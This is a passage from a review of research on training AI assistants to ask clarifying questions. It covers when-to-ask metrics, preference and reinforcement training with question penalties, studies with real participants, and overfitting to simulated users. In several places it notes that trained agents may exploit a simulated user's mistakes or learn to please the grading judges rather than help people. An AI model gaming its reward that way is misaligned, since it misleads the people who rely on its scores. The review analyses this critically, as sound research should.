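Their other measure compares the model's decisions with the human labels, so the model should ask about every ambiguous question and answer every clear one. Llama 2 scored only 53.7%, against 52.1% for random decisions. A separate predictor scored 59.0%. It was another copy of Llama 2 that only decided whether to ask, while the clarify-or-answer model wrote the question or answer. However, using the predictor's decisions slightly lowered F1 (23.9 instead of 24.3) and also lowered direct-answer accuracy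 (to 57.7%).

The two measures conflict on clear questions that the model gets wrong. When someone asks for the release date of *Sea of Monsters*, the assistant should simply answer according to the human label, but should ask a clarifying question according to direct-answer accuracy, because Llama 2 would have given the wrong date. Such cases are common because these small models get most of the clear questions wrong. A predictor that matches the human labels will answer all the clear questions and do badly on direct-answer accuracy.

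F1 also depends on what the model knows, so asking which *Annie* the user means doesn't raise the score if the model knows only the 1982 cast. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model asks more often when it can use the reply. A question's value should reflect whether the model can use the reply, but the hints from their simulated user probably make questions about clear requests look more valuable than they are.

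Neither measure reliably detects an assistant that asks too much. The model should answer directly only when the question is clear and its answer is right, which means asking for clarification on roughly nine questions in ten, so an assistant that always asked would have a direct-answer accuracy of around 90%. Because 1,172 of the 1,960 test questions are ambiguous, it would also match the human labels on 59.8% of them, slightly better than the separate predictor. The most useful comparison is therefore with random choices at the same rate of asking. Compared with those, the learned decisions raised F1 by only 0.9 points for Llama 2 and 1.0 for Gemma.

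The predictor may match human labels better simply because it was trained on them. Zhang and colleagues describe its training target in one place as whether asking a clarifying question would help the system find more answers, and in another as whether people had marked the user's question as ambiguous. With Llama 3, though, the predictor matched the labels slightly less often than the clarify-or-answer model did.

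They also tried prompting chat versions of the models to reason about whether each question was ambiguous. With Llama 2, this gave an F1 of only 15.6. With Llama 3 and Gemma, the prompted models never answered directly.

### Learning the decision from recorded conversations

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to decide whether to ask or answer, using conversations in which each assistant turn is labeled "clarify" or "answer". Its method, action-based contrastive self-training, builds preference pairs in which one reply asks a clarifying question and the other answers.

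Suppose a user asks about a company's revenue, and a table lists revenue for several years. In the recorded conversation, the assistant asks which year the user means. That question becomes the preferred reply, and Gemini Ultra writes a direct answer as the rejected one. If the user had already named the year and the recorded assistant had therefore answered, the rejected reply would be a needless question.

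During training, the model also writes its own reply at each of these points, and another model classifies the reply as a question or an answer. If the classification differs from the label, the reply becomes the rejected one in the pair. If it matches, the conversation continues, with a simulated user answering any questions until the model gives its final answer. The model's own conversation becomes the preferred example if that answer is good and the rejected example if it is bad. Direct Preference Optimization then trains the model on these pairs. The model is therefore penalized for an unnecessary question even if the question wouldn't harm the final answer.

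Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr, a chat version of Mistral 7B, and tested this method on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text. The table compares the method with supervised fine-tuning and with preference training on the original pairs alone. The decision score is an F1 score that gives equal weight to asking and answering. The answer score covers only final answers that followed a clarifying question.

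| Training | Decision, 50 examples | Answer, 50 examples | Decision, 250 examples | Answer, 250 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| Preference training on the original pairs | 59.4 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 57.4 |
| Action-based contrastive self-training | 82.2 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 62.0 |

With 50 examples, training on the opposite-action pairs alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement came from adding the model's own replies and the simulated conversations. The full method's lead over supervised fine-tuning in the decision score shrank from 13.2 points with 50 examples to 2.7 with 250. The method is therefore most useful when labelled conversations are scarce.

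Equal weighting matters because one action is much more common than the other. Gemini Ultra, with ten examples in its prompt and no further training, chose the right action 84.5% of the time but had a decision score of only 49.4. A model that reached the same accuracy by always choosing the more common action would score about 46.

This method's main weakness is that it depends on the labels. If the recorded assistant answered without asking a question, the program rejects any question the model asks, without checking whether the reply would have helped. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such questions are sometimes worth asking, because the labels reflect what the people who made the data found unclear, and the model may need to know something different.

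### Charging for questions

In reinforcement learning, the simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each question. With a penalty of 0.05, the flight conversation with one question scores 0.95 and the one with six scores 0.70, so training favours the shorter one. The discounting in Qian and colleagues' games and the penalty on text in *CollabLLM* work similarly.

A fixed penalty is the same for every question, even though some are much harder to answer. A traveller knows straight away whether she wants a morning flight but may have to search the house for her passport to give its expiry date. Sun and colleagues therefore base the penalty on the user's effort. Their agent finds the functions to change in a piece of software and answers difficult research questions by searching documents. A language model first rewrites each complete request as a vague one, which shortens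 the software requests from an average of 194 words to 11.

The simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, sees the complete request and grades the effort that each question demands. A low-effort question is one that the complete request answers. A medium-effort question asks for something outside it, so the user thinks about it and ends up saying "I don't know". A high-effort question would require the user to do more work, such as reading the code. The total reward is

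R = task result + question score + preference score

The question score is +0.05 if all the questions are low-effort, −0.1 for each medium-effort question and −0.5 for each high-effort one. It is added to the task result. Suppose the agent would get a task result of 0.6 by guessing, and one low-effort question raises it to 0.8. The total is then 0.85. If the agent also asks a high-effort question that raises the result to 0.9, the −0.5 penalty replaces the bonus and the total drops to 0.4, so the agent learns to look in the code itself instead of asking.

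Before comparing attempts, the program raises any total below 0 to 0 and lowers any total above 1 to 1. An attempt that fails completely scores 0 however many bad questions it includes, so the penalties only discourage bad questions in attempts that get at least part of the task right.

The preference score depends on whether the agent interacts the way the user likes. Sun and colleagues wrote 20 preferences and used 12 of them in training. One user doesn't want any questions, and the agent loses a full point for asking one, which is the most it can earn from the task. Another wants at least three questions, and the agent loses a point for each one it falls short. Others only answer multiple-choice questions, or want the agent to try the task before it asks.

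In the preliminary experiments, adding the penalties cut the average number of questions from 4.65 to 0.81 and raised the share of good ones from 51% to 90%. But the average number of good questions fell from 2.39 to 0.72. The agent seems to have learned to ask less in general, even though low-effort questions carried no penalty. With the bonuses added, it asked 1.10 questions on average, 1.02 of them good. Sun and colleagues chose the sizes of the penalties and bonuses by trial, and the question counts alone don't show whether the agent needed the good questions it stopped asking.

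The main experiment suggests that an agent can learn to ask less of users with little loss in task performance. An agent trained with the full reward scored 56.3 on finding the right functions, compared with 56.8 for one rewarded only for the task. But 75.6% of its sessions required little effort from the simulated user, compared with 42.5%. A session also fails this effort test if the agent gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything. On the research tasks, the agent with the full reward did slightly better on both measures. The effort measure is close to what the agent was trained on, so the nearly unchanged task score is the more informative result.

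After training, the agent also asked about 100% of vague software requests, up from 50%, and 85% of vague research requests, up from 51%. It still seldom asked about complete requests. This distinction is useful but easy to learn, because an 11-word summary of a 194-word request nearly always leaves out something important. Many real requests fall between these two extremes.

The evaluation is less informative about users who dislike questions, because Sun and colleagues calculate the preference score only from sessions in which the agent asked at least one question. An agent that correctly asks such a user nothing gets no credit, so the score can't measure whether it learned not to ask.

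### A user who loses patience

Pranav and colleagues don't charge for questions. Their assistant has to use its whole budget in training, so it can't gain by asking more. They trained one version with an impatient simulated user, who may stop answering earlier. The number of questions this user will answer, p, follows the rule

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^α

Here B is the question budget and b is any number from 1 to B. If α is 1, the user is equally likely to stop after any question. Pranav and colleagues set α to 1.5, a rule-of-thumb value that makes later stops more likely than early ones. With a budget of eight, the chance that the user answers only one question is (1/8)^1.5, or about 4%. The chance is about 35% for four or fewer and about 18% for all eight. On average, the user answers just over five.

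The program gives the simulated user the same patience in all 32 conversations about a request. Otherwise a conversation could score above average just because its user happened to stay longer.

Training with an impatient user gives the assistant more reason to order its questions well than to ask fewer of them. When the user stops answering, the assistant writes its description from the information it has, so it loses only the answers it didn't get. It should therefore learn to ask about the most important details first. But the version trained this way showed no clear advantage with impatient users. When it had to use its full budget, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with a patient user. When it could choose when to stop, the figures were 57.7% and 61.9%.

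Pranav and colleagues let the assistant choose whether to ask another question. Before each question, they separately prompt the same model to reply "yes" if anything that could matter to the user is still unclear and "no" otherwise. The assistant is allowed two questions per hidden detail, so it could ask too many as well as too few.

Training made both versions ask far more questions than the untrained assistant, but they still stopped too early because neither had practised stopping. With a patient user, the version trained with impatient users asked about 3.8 questions and recovered about 63% of the details, about 13 percentage points less than with its full budget. The version trained with patient users asked about 6.7 questions and recovered 70%.

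Asking fewer questions didn't necessarily mean less work for the user. The impatient-trained version recovered nine-tenths as much as the patient-trained version with little more than half the questions. But with the full budget and a patient user, its questions were about 37 words longer than the untrained assistant's, while the patient-trained version's were about 26 words longer.

The simulated user's patience also doesn't depend on what the assistant asks, so the user is as likely to leave after five good questions as after five useless ones. Pranav and colleagues suggest linking patience to how much important information the user still has to give. They base this on their study, where people answered fewer questions from the trained assistant than from the untrained one, perhaps because they felt they had already told it enough.

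## Do real people benefit from questions learned with simulated users?

So far, nearly all the evidence that training improves an assistant's questions comes from conversations with simulated users. A few research groups have also tested their trained assistants with people, who usually got better results from the trained assistant or liked it more. But the gains were often smaller than in simulation, and the tasks were better suited to clarifying questions than many ordinary requests are. Another study with people, a 283-person comparison by Suh and colleagues, mainly tested which simulated user to train with.

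### Recreating a photograph

Pranav and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies, using the picture assistant from the caution-sign example. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They recruited native English speakers on Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

In each round, a participant saw a photograph from the test set and tried to get an image generator to recreate it. The participant wrote a request, then answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, one at a time, and could stop at any point. The assistant then wrote a description, and the generator made one picture from it. The participant didn't see the description and couldn't change the picture.

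Each person played three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained Qwen3-8B it started from, in random order. Both assistants had the same instructions and asked a question at every turn, so the study compares their questions but doesn't test whether an assistant can tell when to ask.

The analysis covers 456 rounds by 76 of the 79 participants. Pranav and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who finished in under 30 minutes, but lowered the limit to 25. They say the change affects only three people.

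### How much closer the pictures came

Pranav and colleagues used a model to turn each text and picture into a long list of numbers that represents its content. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they match perfectly and lower if they differ. The researchers calculated the gain by subtracting the first picture's similarity to the photograph from the final picture's similarity to it. They did the same for the texts, and used the photograph's detailed human-written caption as a second reference.

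The table shows the average gains. The last column estimates the difference between the assistants if participants had answered the same number of questions about the same photograph with both. (The last two intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.)

| Similarity between | Gain, untrained | Gain, trained | Difference | Difference at equal numbers of answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
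| Description and caption | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.034 (0.016 to 0.052) |
| Picture and photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.014 (0.005 to 0.024) |
| Picture and caption | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.023 (0.011 to 0.035) |
| Description and photograph | −0.020 | −0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

The trained assistant did better on every measure, and every difference was statistically significant with or without the adjustment. The negative numbers in the last row mean the final description matched the photograph less well than the participant's own request did. Pranav and colleagues think a description's length and level of detail may affect this measure.

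The paper emphasises differences adjusted for the number of questions answered, but participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant. More answers went with slightly better pictures, so the untrained assistant benefited from its longer conversations. The unadjusted difference reflects what participants got, and for the picture it is about half as large, with an interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.014. The adjusted figure is also harder to interpret because participants chose when to stop. Someone who answers four questions because they seem useful is not in the same situation as someone who answers four because the assistant still hasn't asked about the main subject.

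Either way, the effect is small. The plain difference for the picture is less than a fifth of the standard deviation across rounds. In simulation, when the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail and the user answered them all, the same training improved the picture by 0.050 and the description by 0.157, about seven and nine times the plain differences with people. One likely reason is that people's first requests, with a median of 74 words, left out less than the simulated user's did, so there was less for the questions to recover.

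The trained assistant's advantage was clearest in rounds with three to five answers, where it was significant on all four measures. At four answers, its gain was 0.023 higher for the picture (interval 0.009 to 0.038) and 0.057 higher for the description (0.026 to 0.088). No measure showed a significant difference in rounds with one answer or none, which made up at least a quarter of all rounds. This is consistent with the benefit coming from the conversation.

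### Fewer answers, but longer ones

Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one. For the same photograph, they answered 2.27 fewer questions with the trained assistant (interval 1.72 to 2.82). Rounds with the trained assistant were also shorter, averaging 440 seconds instead of 534, and this seems to be entirely because participants answered fewer questions. For the same number of answers, rounds with the trained assistant took 2 seconds longer, with a standard error of 31 seconds.

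The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. Pranav and colleagues caution that these measures don't show that participants found the task less tiring.

The lower cost mentioned in the abstract is the cost of running the assistant. The trained version generated 2,698 tokens per round, compared with 5,563 for the untrained one, because it reasoned less before replying. With the number of answers held equal, it still used 1,420 fewer tokens (interval 1,146 to 1,695).

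Participants may have stopped sooner because they felt they had told the assistant enough, or because the longer questions tired them faster. The counts fit both explanations. Asking participants why they stopped would be an easy way to find out.

Pranav and colleagues also used a language model to summarise how the questions changed. The trained assistant asked more broad questions, such as "What should be included in the foreground", while the untrained one asked more narrow ones, such as "What color are the lanterns?" People answered narrow questions with fragments ("Brown table") or guesses ("I think maybe gothic revival"), and broad ones with full sentences and less hedging. The simulated user could give only one detail at a time, but a person looking at a photograph can describe the whole foreground in one reply, which may be why fewer answers were enough.

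### Writing a document together

*CollabLLM* recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a document with an assistant, and measured what they thought of it. Each person was randomly given one of three assistants without knowing which: the trained model, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B it started from, or a version of Llama prompted to ask clarifying questions and take initiative in other ways. The prompted version is useful because it shows how much a prompt can do without training, a comparison that Pranav and colleagues' study lacks.

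Of the people who used the trained assistant, 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for ordinary Llama. If the three assistants had about the same number of users, this 21-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. The trained assistant also increased user satisfaction by 17.6%, according to the *CollabLLM* conference abstract. The gains look smaller against the better of the two other assistants, at 0.12 rating points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, according to Microsoft's summary of *CollabLLM*.

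People spent 10.4% less time with the trained assistant than with ordinary Llama, and 15.6% less than with the proactive version, which was Llama prompted to ask questions. This implies that the prompt alone made people about 6% slower than they were with ordinary Llama. The proactive version adapted well to what people wrote, but it tended to forget earlier information and repeat itself. These results are some evidence that training has benefits that an instruction to ask questions doesn't.

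The study shows that people, and not just the language model judge, notice the engagement that the training rewarded. It is weaker evidence that the documents were better, because the participants did the rating, and those who enjoyed the conversation may have rated the result more generously. The trained assistant also offers suggestions, so we can't credit its better ratings to clarifying questions alone.

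### Five people and a set of games

Qian and colleagues trained assistants on games with a simulated user and conclude that their models transfer well to other simulated users "and even real users in certain evaluations". The study with real users had five participants. Pranav and colleagues call it preliminary and say its simplified procedure is vulnerable to data leakage, meaning information a test should keep hidden can reach whoever is being tested.

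Pranav and colleagues have their own larger study to promote, and they don't show that a leak happened. But the small number of participants is reason enough for caution. If two assistants were equally good and each of five people picked a favourite at random, all five would pick the same one in about one of every 16 such studies. Results from so few people can suggest that the training transfers, but they can't show how much it helps.

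### Earlier tests on human language

Researchers were comparing simulated and real conversations before large language models existed. *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) trained a small bot to answer questions about films. A program acting as a teacher asked the bot a question, and the bot could ask one back before answering.

For two of their nine tasks, Li and colleagues also had crowd workers write the teacher's side, and collected about 10,000 training conversations for each. In one task, the bot has the relevant facts and asks whether a particular fact matters to the question. In the other, it lacks the fact it needs and says "I don't know. What's the answer?" The worker tells it, and after some unrelated conversation the bot has to give the answer.

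The table shows how often the best type of bot answered correctly when tested on the workers' language. Bots in the "asks" columns asked questions in both training and testing, and the others never did.

| Training conversations | Checking a fact, never asks | Checking a fact, asks | Missing fact, never asks | Missing fact, asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 66.5% | 71.4% | 34.9% | 78.8% |
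| Written by crowd workers | 71.2% | 77.4% | 30.8% | 79.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 79.2% | 36.8% | 82.5% |

Bots that asked questions did better when trained on the workers' conversations than on the simulated ones, although there were more than ten times as many simulated ones. The gap was 6 points for bots that checked a fact and less than 1 point for bots that asked for a missing fact. This may be because the simulated teacher built its replies from a few templates, while a worker might write "No we were looking for who wrote the film not who starred in it." A bot that checks facts has to understand such a reply, whereas a bot that asks for the answer only has to find it there. Training on both kinds of data worked best, so the simulated conversations were still useful.

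Asking helped only the bots that had practised it, and it helped them in every row. A bot trained on the workers' conversations without asking questions got 71.2% right when it answered without asking, and 70.3% when the test conversation included a question to the teacher. Bots that had practised asking got 67.9% when they couldn't ask.

This is an early sign that simulated practice transfers to human language, but it isn't a test with live users, because the workers wrote their replies separately and never talked to the trained bot. Asking for the answer also isn't the same as asking a clarifying question, since the teacher's question was already clear.

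Yu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions*, let people use their system. It matches a short description to a phone support article or one of 200 bird species, asking yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to narrow the options. A formula picks the question that should reduce uncertainty the most. Practice with a simulated user mainly taught the system when to stop asking. The system earned 20 points for the right match, and lost 10 for a wrong one and half a point for each question.

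The simulated user drew its answers at random from statistics on how crowd workers had labelled each article or bird, rather than from a language model. In the human test, people saw a phone problem or a picture of a bird, typed a description and answered the system's questions.

| Version | Support articles, simulated users | Support articles, people | Birds, simulated users | Birds, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
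| No questions | 38% | 30% | 23% | 20% |
| Fixed number of questions | 71% | 53% | 39% | 37% |
| Learned when to stop | 79% | 57% | 49% | 45% |

With real people, asking questions improved the system's accuracy by 25 points on birds, compared with 26 in simulation, and by 27 points on support articles, compared with 41. Learning when to stop was better than always asking a fixed number of questions, by 4 points on the articles and 8 on birds. The paper doesn't include the number of participants or error margins for the human test, so the 4-point gain could be due to chance.

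The system probably transferred this well to real people partly because they could choose only from a fixed set of answers, nearly the same set the simulated user had. For example, when one person wanted to text a friend's landline, the system asked "Do you want to send or receive text?" The person replied "Yes", and the system still found the right article. People can type anything to a chat assistant, so it is more likely to get replies that its simulated user never gave.

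### What the tasks leave out

The participants who recreated photographs had a fixed goal, so they could answer a question about the foreground by looking at the photograph. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may have no foreground in mind, and a broad question like "What should be included in the foreground" leaves them to come up with one. Yu and colleagues' test also assigned people goals, using phone problems and bird pictures. The document task in *CollabLLM* is closer to ordinary use because no reference document defines the right result.

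Although participants had a fixed goal and could look at the photograph throughout, they still left out details that the questions recovered. But the study can't show whether the assistant would help people work out what they want, which is different from helping them describe something they can see.

Pranav and colleagues also paid participants $12 an hour and offered a $2 bonus that depended on how closely the pictures matched the photographs, though they gave everyone the bonus in the end. Even with pay, the median participant answered three of a possible 15 questions. Unpaid users might answer even fewer, and the trained assistant had no clear advantage in rounds with one answer or none. But people may put more effort into a picture they want for themselves than into copying a stranger's photograph.

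The photograph study also didn't compare asking questions with the main alternative, which is letting people correct a first attempt. Most image tools allow this, but in the study the generator made its final picture only after the questions, and participants couldn't ask for changes. As the traveller's example showed, letting the person correct a guess can be better than asking first when mistakes are easy to fix, as they usually are in a picture. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a picture immediately and letting them spend the same seven minutes or so correcting it.

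Another gap is that Pranav and colleagues compared their assistant only with its own untrained version, a small open model. This is the right way to isolate the effect of training, but most people who want a picture can use a much larger general-purpose model, which might ask equally good questions with only a prompt or write a better description from the first request. The proactive version of Llama in the *CollabLLM* study partly fills this gap, but it was also a small model.

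## Do trained models overfit to the simulated user?

Some trained models do overfit to the simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-played user, and its scores in simulation rose by 20 points out of 100, but people who compared it with the untrained version showed no preference. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent whose results with an unfamiliar simulated user got worse late in training, while its results with the familiar one held steady. Neither group counted clarifying questions, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about question-asking. Comparing simulated users with real people can show which of the simulated users' habits an assistant could come to rely on.

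### How a simulated user narrows the training

An assistant controls only its own replies. What happens next depends on the user, so Suh and colleagues treat the user as the rule that moves a conversation forward:

P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, aₜ is the assistant's reply, and oₜ₊₁ is the conversation after the user responds. The user's behavior determines the probability of each oₜ₊₁ given oₜ and aₜ, so a different user gives the assistant different conversations to practise on, even if the tasks and the reward stay the same.

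Suppose the assistant asks a traveller, "When do you want to leave, and what's your budget?" A cooperative simulated user will nearly always answer both parts. A real person might write "not too early", ask why the budget matters, or repeat the original request in more confusing words. An assistant trained only with the simulated user learns that asking two questions at once works. It rarely has to follow up on a partial answer, and its training reward doesn't reveal that it lacks this practice.

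Overfitting to the simulated user can hurt the assistant in two ways. The assistant may lack practice with other kinds of users, so its gains from training are smaller with them. Or it may rely more and more on something that works only with the simulated user, such as a phrase that draws out extra hints, and further training can then make it worse with everyone else. Both problems grow over a long conversation, because an unexpected reply puts the assistant in a situation it has seldom seen, which makes its next reply more likely to be poor.

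Robotics researchers have the same problem with simulated physics. They often vary the friction and appearance of objects during training so that the robot doesn't depend on one setting. Suh and colleagues also build on a 2019 experiment by Micah Carroll and colleagues, in which an agent that had practised with a model of human players could coordinate with real people in the cooperative video game Overcooked.

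### The same assistant with different training partners

Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user. Every assistant started from the same model, which has 3 billion parameters, and the same two judges scored every training conversation. The four simulated users all came from a single model with 14 billion parameters:

- a role-played user that wrote all its own messages;
- a role-played user that started from a real person's first message and wrote the rest;
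- a role-played user that also started from a real first message and had a persona, such as "Be Impatient";
- a fine-tuned user, trained on about 269,000 real conversations, that started from a real first message too.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person picked a topic from a list and saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side. At each turn they chose the better reply and the conversation continued from it, for at least five turns. The study included the untrained assistant, the one trained with the fully role-played user and the one trained with the fine-tuned user.

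| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the fine-tuned user gave people a moderate benefit, while training with the role-played user gave no measurable benefit. In their comments, participants often called the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user personal and natural, though some found its responses too long. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the role-played user, but often found it stiff and full of bullet points.

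The comparison between the fine-tuned user and the fully role-played user doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the role-played user also made up its first message. Some of the fine-tuned user's advantage may come from real opening messages instead. The fully role-played user was also the least realistic of the three role-played versions. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulated user, so the intervals reflect the choice of participants but not how much a second training run would differ.

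### Swapping partners after training

Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with every simulated user to see whether the gains depended on the one used in training. They added a second fine-tuned user that none of the assistants had trained with. It was trained on later conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the average score out of 100 for the whole conversation.

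| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-played | Trained with role-played, real first message | Trained with role-played, real first message and persona | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-played, real first message and persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
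| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned, new to all | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fully role-played user scored 88.5 with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. This 15.6-point drop overstates the overfitting, because the fine-tuned user is harder to satisfy and the untrained assistant also scored lower with it. The gain over the untrained assistant is a fairer measure. It fell by two-fifths, from 20.0 points with the role-played user to 12.0 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user kept nearly all of its gain when tested with the role-played user (20.2 points, compared with 21.6 with the fine-tuned user).

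The trained assistant still gained 12 points with an unfamiliar simulated user, but it did not please people more than the untrained one did. One possible reason is that the simulated test used the same kind of grading as the training reward, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with the judges.

When tested with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on role-played replies to real first messages fell further behind the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as conversations got longer. When both were tested with the role-played user, the gap hardly changed with length. This would be expected if unfamiliar replies lead to more unfamiliar situations.

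### Personas and larger simulators

More realistic role-play helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues measured the effect on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real chatbot conversations. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and three judge models not used in training check it against about eleven requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of them.

| Simulated user in training | Parameters of the simulated user | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
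|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 14 billion | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-played, real first message | 14 billion | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-played, real first message and persona | 14 billion | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-played, real first message and persona | 32 billion (newer model) | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 billion | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 billion | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 32 billion | 75.0% | 64.8% |

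The share of requirements met differs by 7.9 points between the fully role-played user and the fine-tuned user of the same size. Starting from real first messages added 3.0 of those points. Personas added about one more, which is within the margin of error.

Using a larger model to role-play the user made no significant difference to the trained assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluent messages without making them more like a person's. Using a larger model for the fine-tuned user did lead to a better assistant. The larger fine-tuned models also predicted real users' words more accurately, which fits the idea that they imitate people more closely.

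WildBench may favour the fine-tuned user's assistant, because the benchmark's requests come from the same collection of conversations used to fine-tune that user. The researchers kept the test conversations out of the training, but the same kind of people wrote both sets. The assistant's advantage was largest for creative writing, at 12.9 points over the fully role-played user's assistant, and not significant for maths and coding, where a reply is usually right or wrong whatever the user's manner.

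### What the comparison says about asking

Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred overall. They didn't count clarifying questions or check whether any question recovered missing information, so the study can't show that training with a fine-tuned user teaches an assistant to ask better questions.

The human study would also have been a poor test of clarifying questions. Before they started, participants answered questions such as who the audience for their blog post was, so they had already thought about some of what an assistant might ask. They also compared replies side by side, so a reply that only asked a question would usually have appeared next to a draft.

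The study does support the narrower conclusion that a high score with the simulated user used in training is weak evidence that an assistant will help people. The same training procedure produced a better assistant for people when it used one simulated user, but no measurable improvement when it used another.

Despite this result, role-played users may still be able to teach an assistant to ask. Pranav and colleagues also trained with a prompted model as the simulated user, and their assistant helped people recreate photographs. But their simulated user had strict rules and a list of specific facts, whereas the fully role-played user in Suh and colleagues' experiment had only general guidelines, such as being brief and vague at first.

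Training with a fine-tuned simulated user could even be a poor way to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. The simulated user in this study was trained on chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which seldom ask such questions unprompted, so it probably saw few examples of how people answer them. Suh and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that, as training changes the assistant, it steers conversations into situations the real data doesn't cover. The simulated user may behave unrealistically in those situations, and the assistant can exploit its mistakes.

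The hidden summary of each person's goal also lacked detail. One mentioned only converting a website into a PDF, so the simulated user would have to make up an answer if the assistant asked about page size or margins.

One remedy is to start each simulated conversation from part of a real one and continue it for only a turn or two, so that mistakes don't accumulate. Suh and colleagues point out that an assistant trained this way may not learn strategies whose benefits come later, such as asking clarifying questions. They also suggest periodically updating the simulated user with new conversations between people and the trained assistant.

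### When more training makes the agent worse

Zeng and colleagues train agents for tasks such as booking business travel under a company's rules. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. A program then computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct final state, so the reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. This is useful for studying overfitting because the agent can raise its reward only by getting the records closer to the correct state, not by sounding helpful.

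Zeng and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer and varied its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. If a possible next word has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the customer would start its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Well" 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it would start with "Yes" about 98% of the time, because 0.6¹⁰ is nearly 58 times as large as 0.4¹⁰. The customer becomes almost deterministic, so whatever worked on it once will probably work again.

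The researchers trained one agent with a simulated customer at temperature 0.1 and another with a less predictable customer at 1.0. The first agent earned more reward and improved faster. They then tested both agents throughout training on τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks, with two models playing the customer.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in testing, the agent trained at 0.1 kept its high scores to the end. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its scores rose and then fell, and on the retail tasks they dropped sharply after peaking around training step 600 to 700. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 stayed stable or kept improving, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

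The test with DeepSeek-V3.2 used the same tasks, so if the agent had forgotten how to do retail tasks, it would have got worse with both customers. It got worse only with the unfamiliar one, which points to the customer's habits as the cause. Testing only with the training customer would have missed this decline, but testing with a second simulated customer would have shown when to stop training.

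Zeng and colleagues present the result as curves from what appears to be one run per setting, and they don't show a conversation in which the agent exploits the customer. The agent could have learned to ask leading questions, to phrase confirmations in ways DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to accept, or to do something unrelated to questions. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the result doesn't show how either agent would do with people. The paper's main result, a rise in overall success from 40.7% to 79.5%, comes from a test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, although that agent had trained at the higher temperature.

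Raising the temperature mostly varies how a model does what it already tends to do. If a model nearly always gives the missing fact unprompted after a mistake, a higher temperature will produce that fact in many wordings. Zeng and colleagues call raising the temperature an initial step and suggest using several different models as customers, along with interruptions and varied personas.

### What people leave out after a wrong guess

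One of the clearest differences between simulated users and people is how they reply to a mistake. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The user knows facts that are missing from the records, for example that one driver must be back by 10:00. The agent can ask about specific things before submitting a plan, and may revise the plan twice if the user rejects it.

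Nineteen people played the user in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After the agent gave a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary role-played user.

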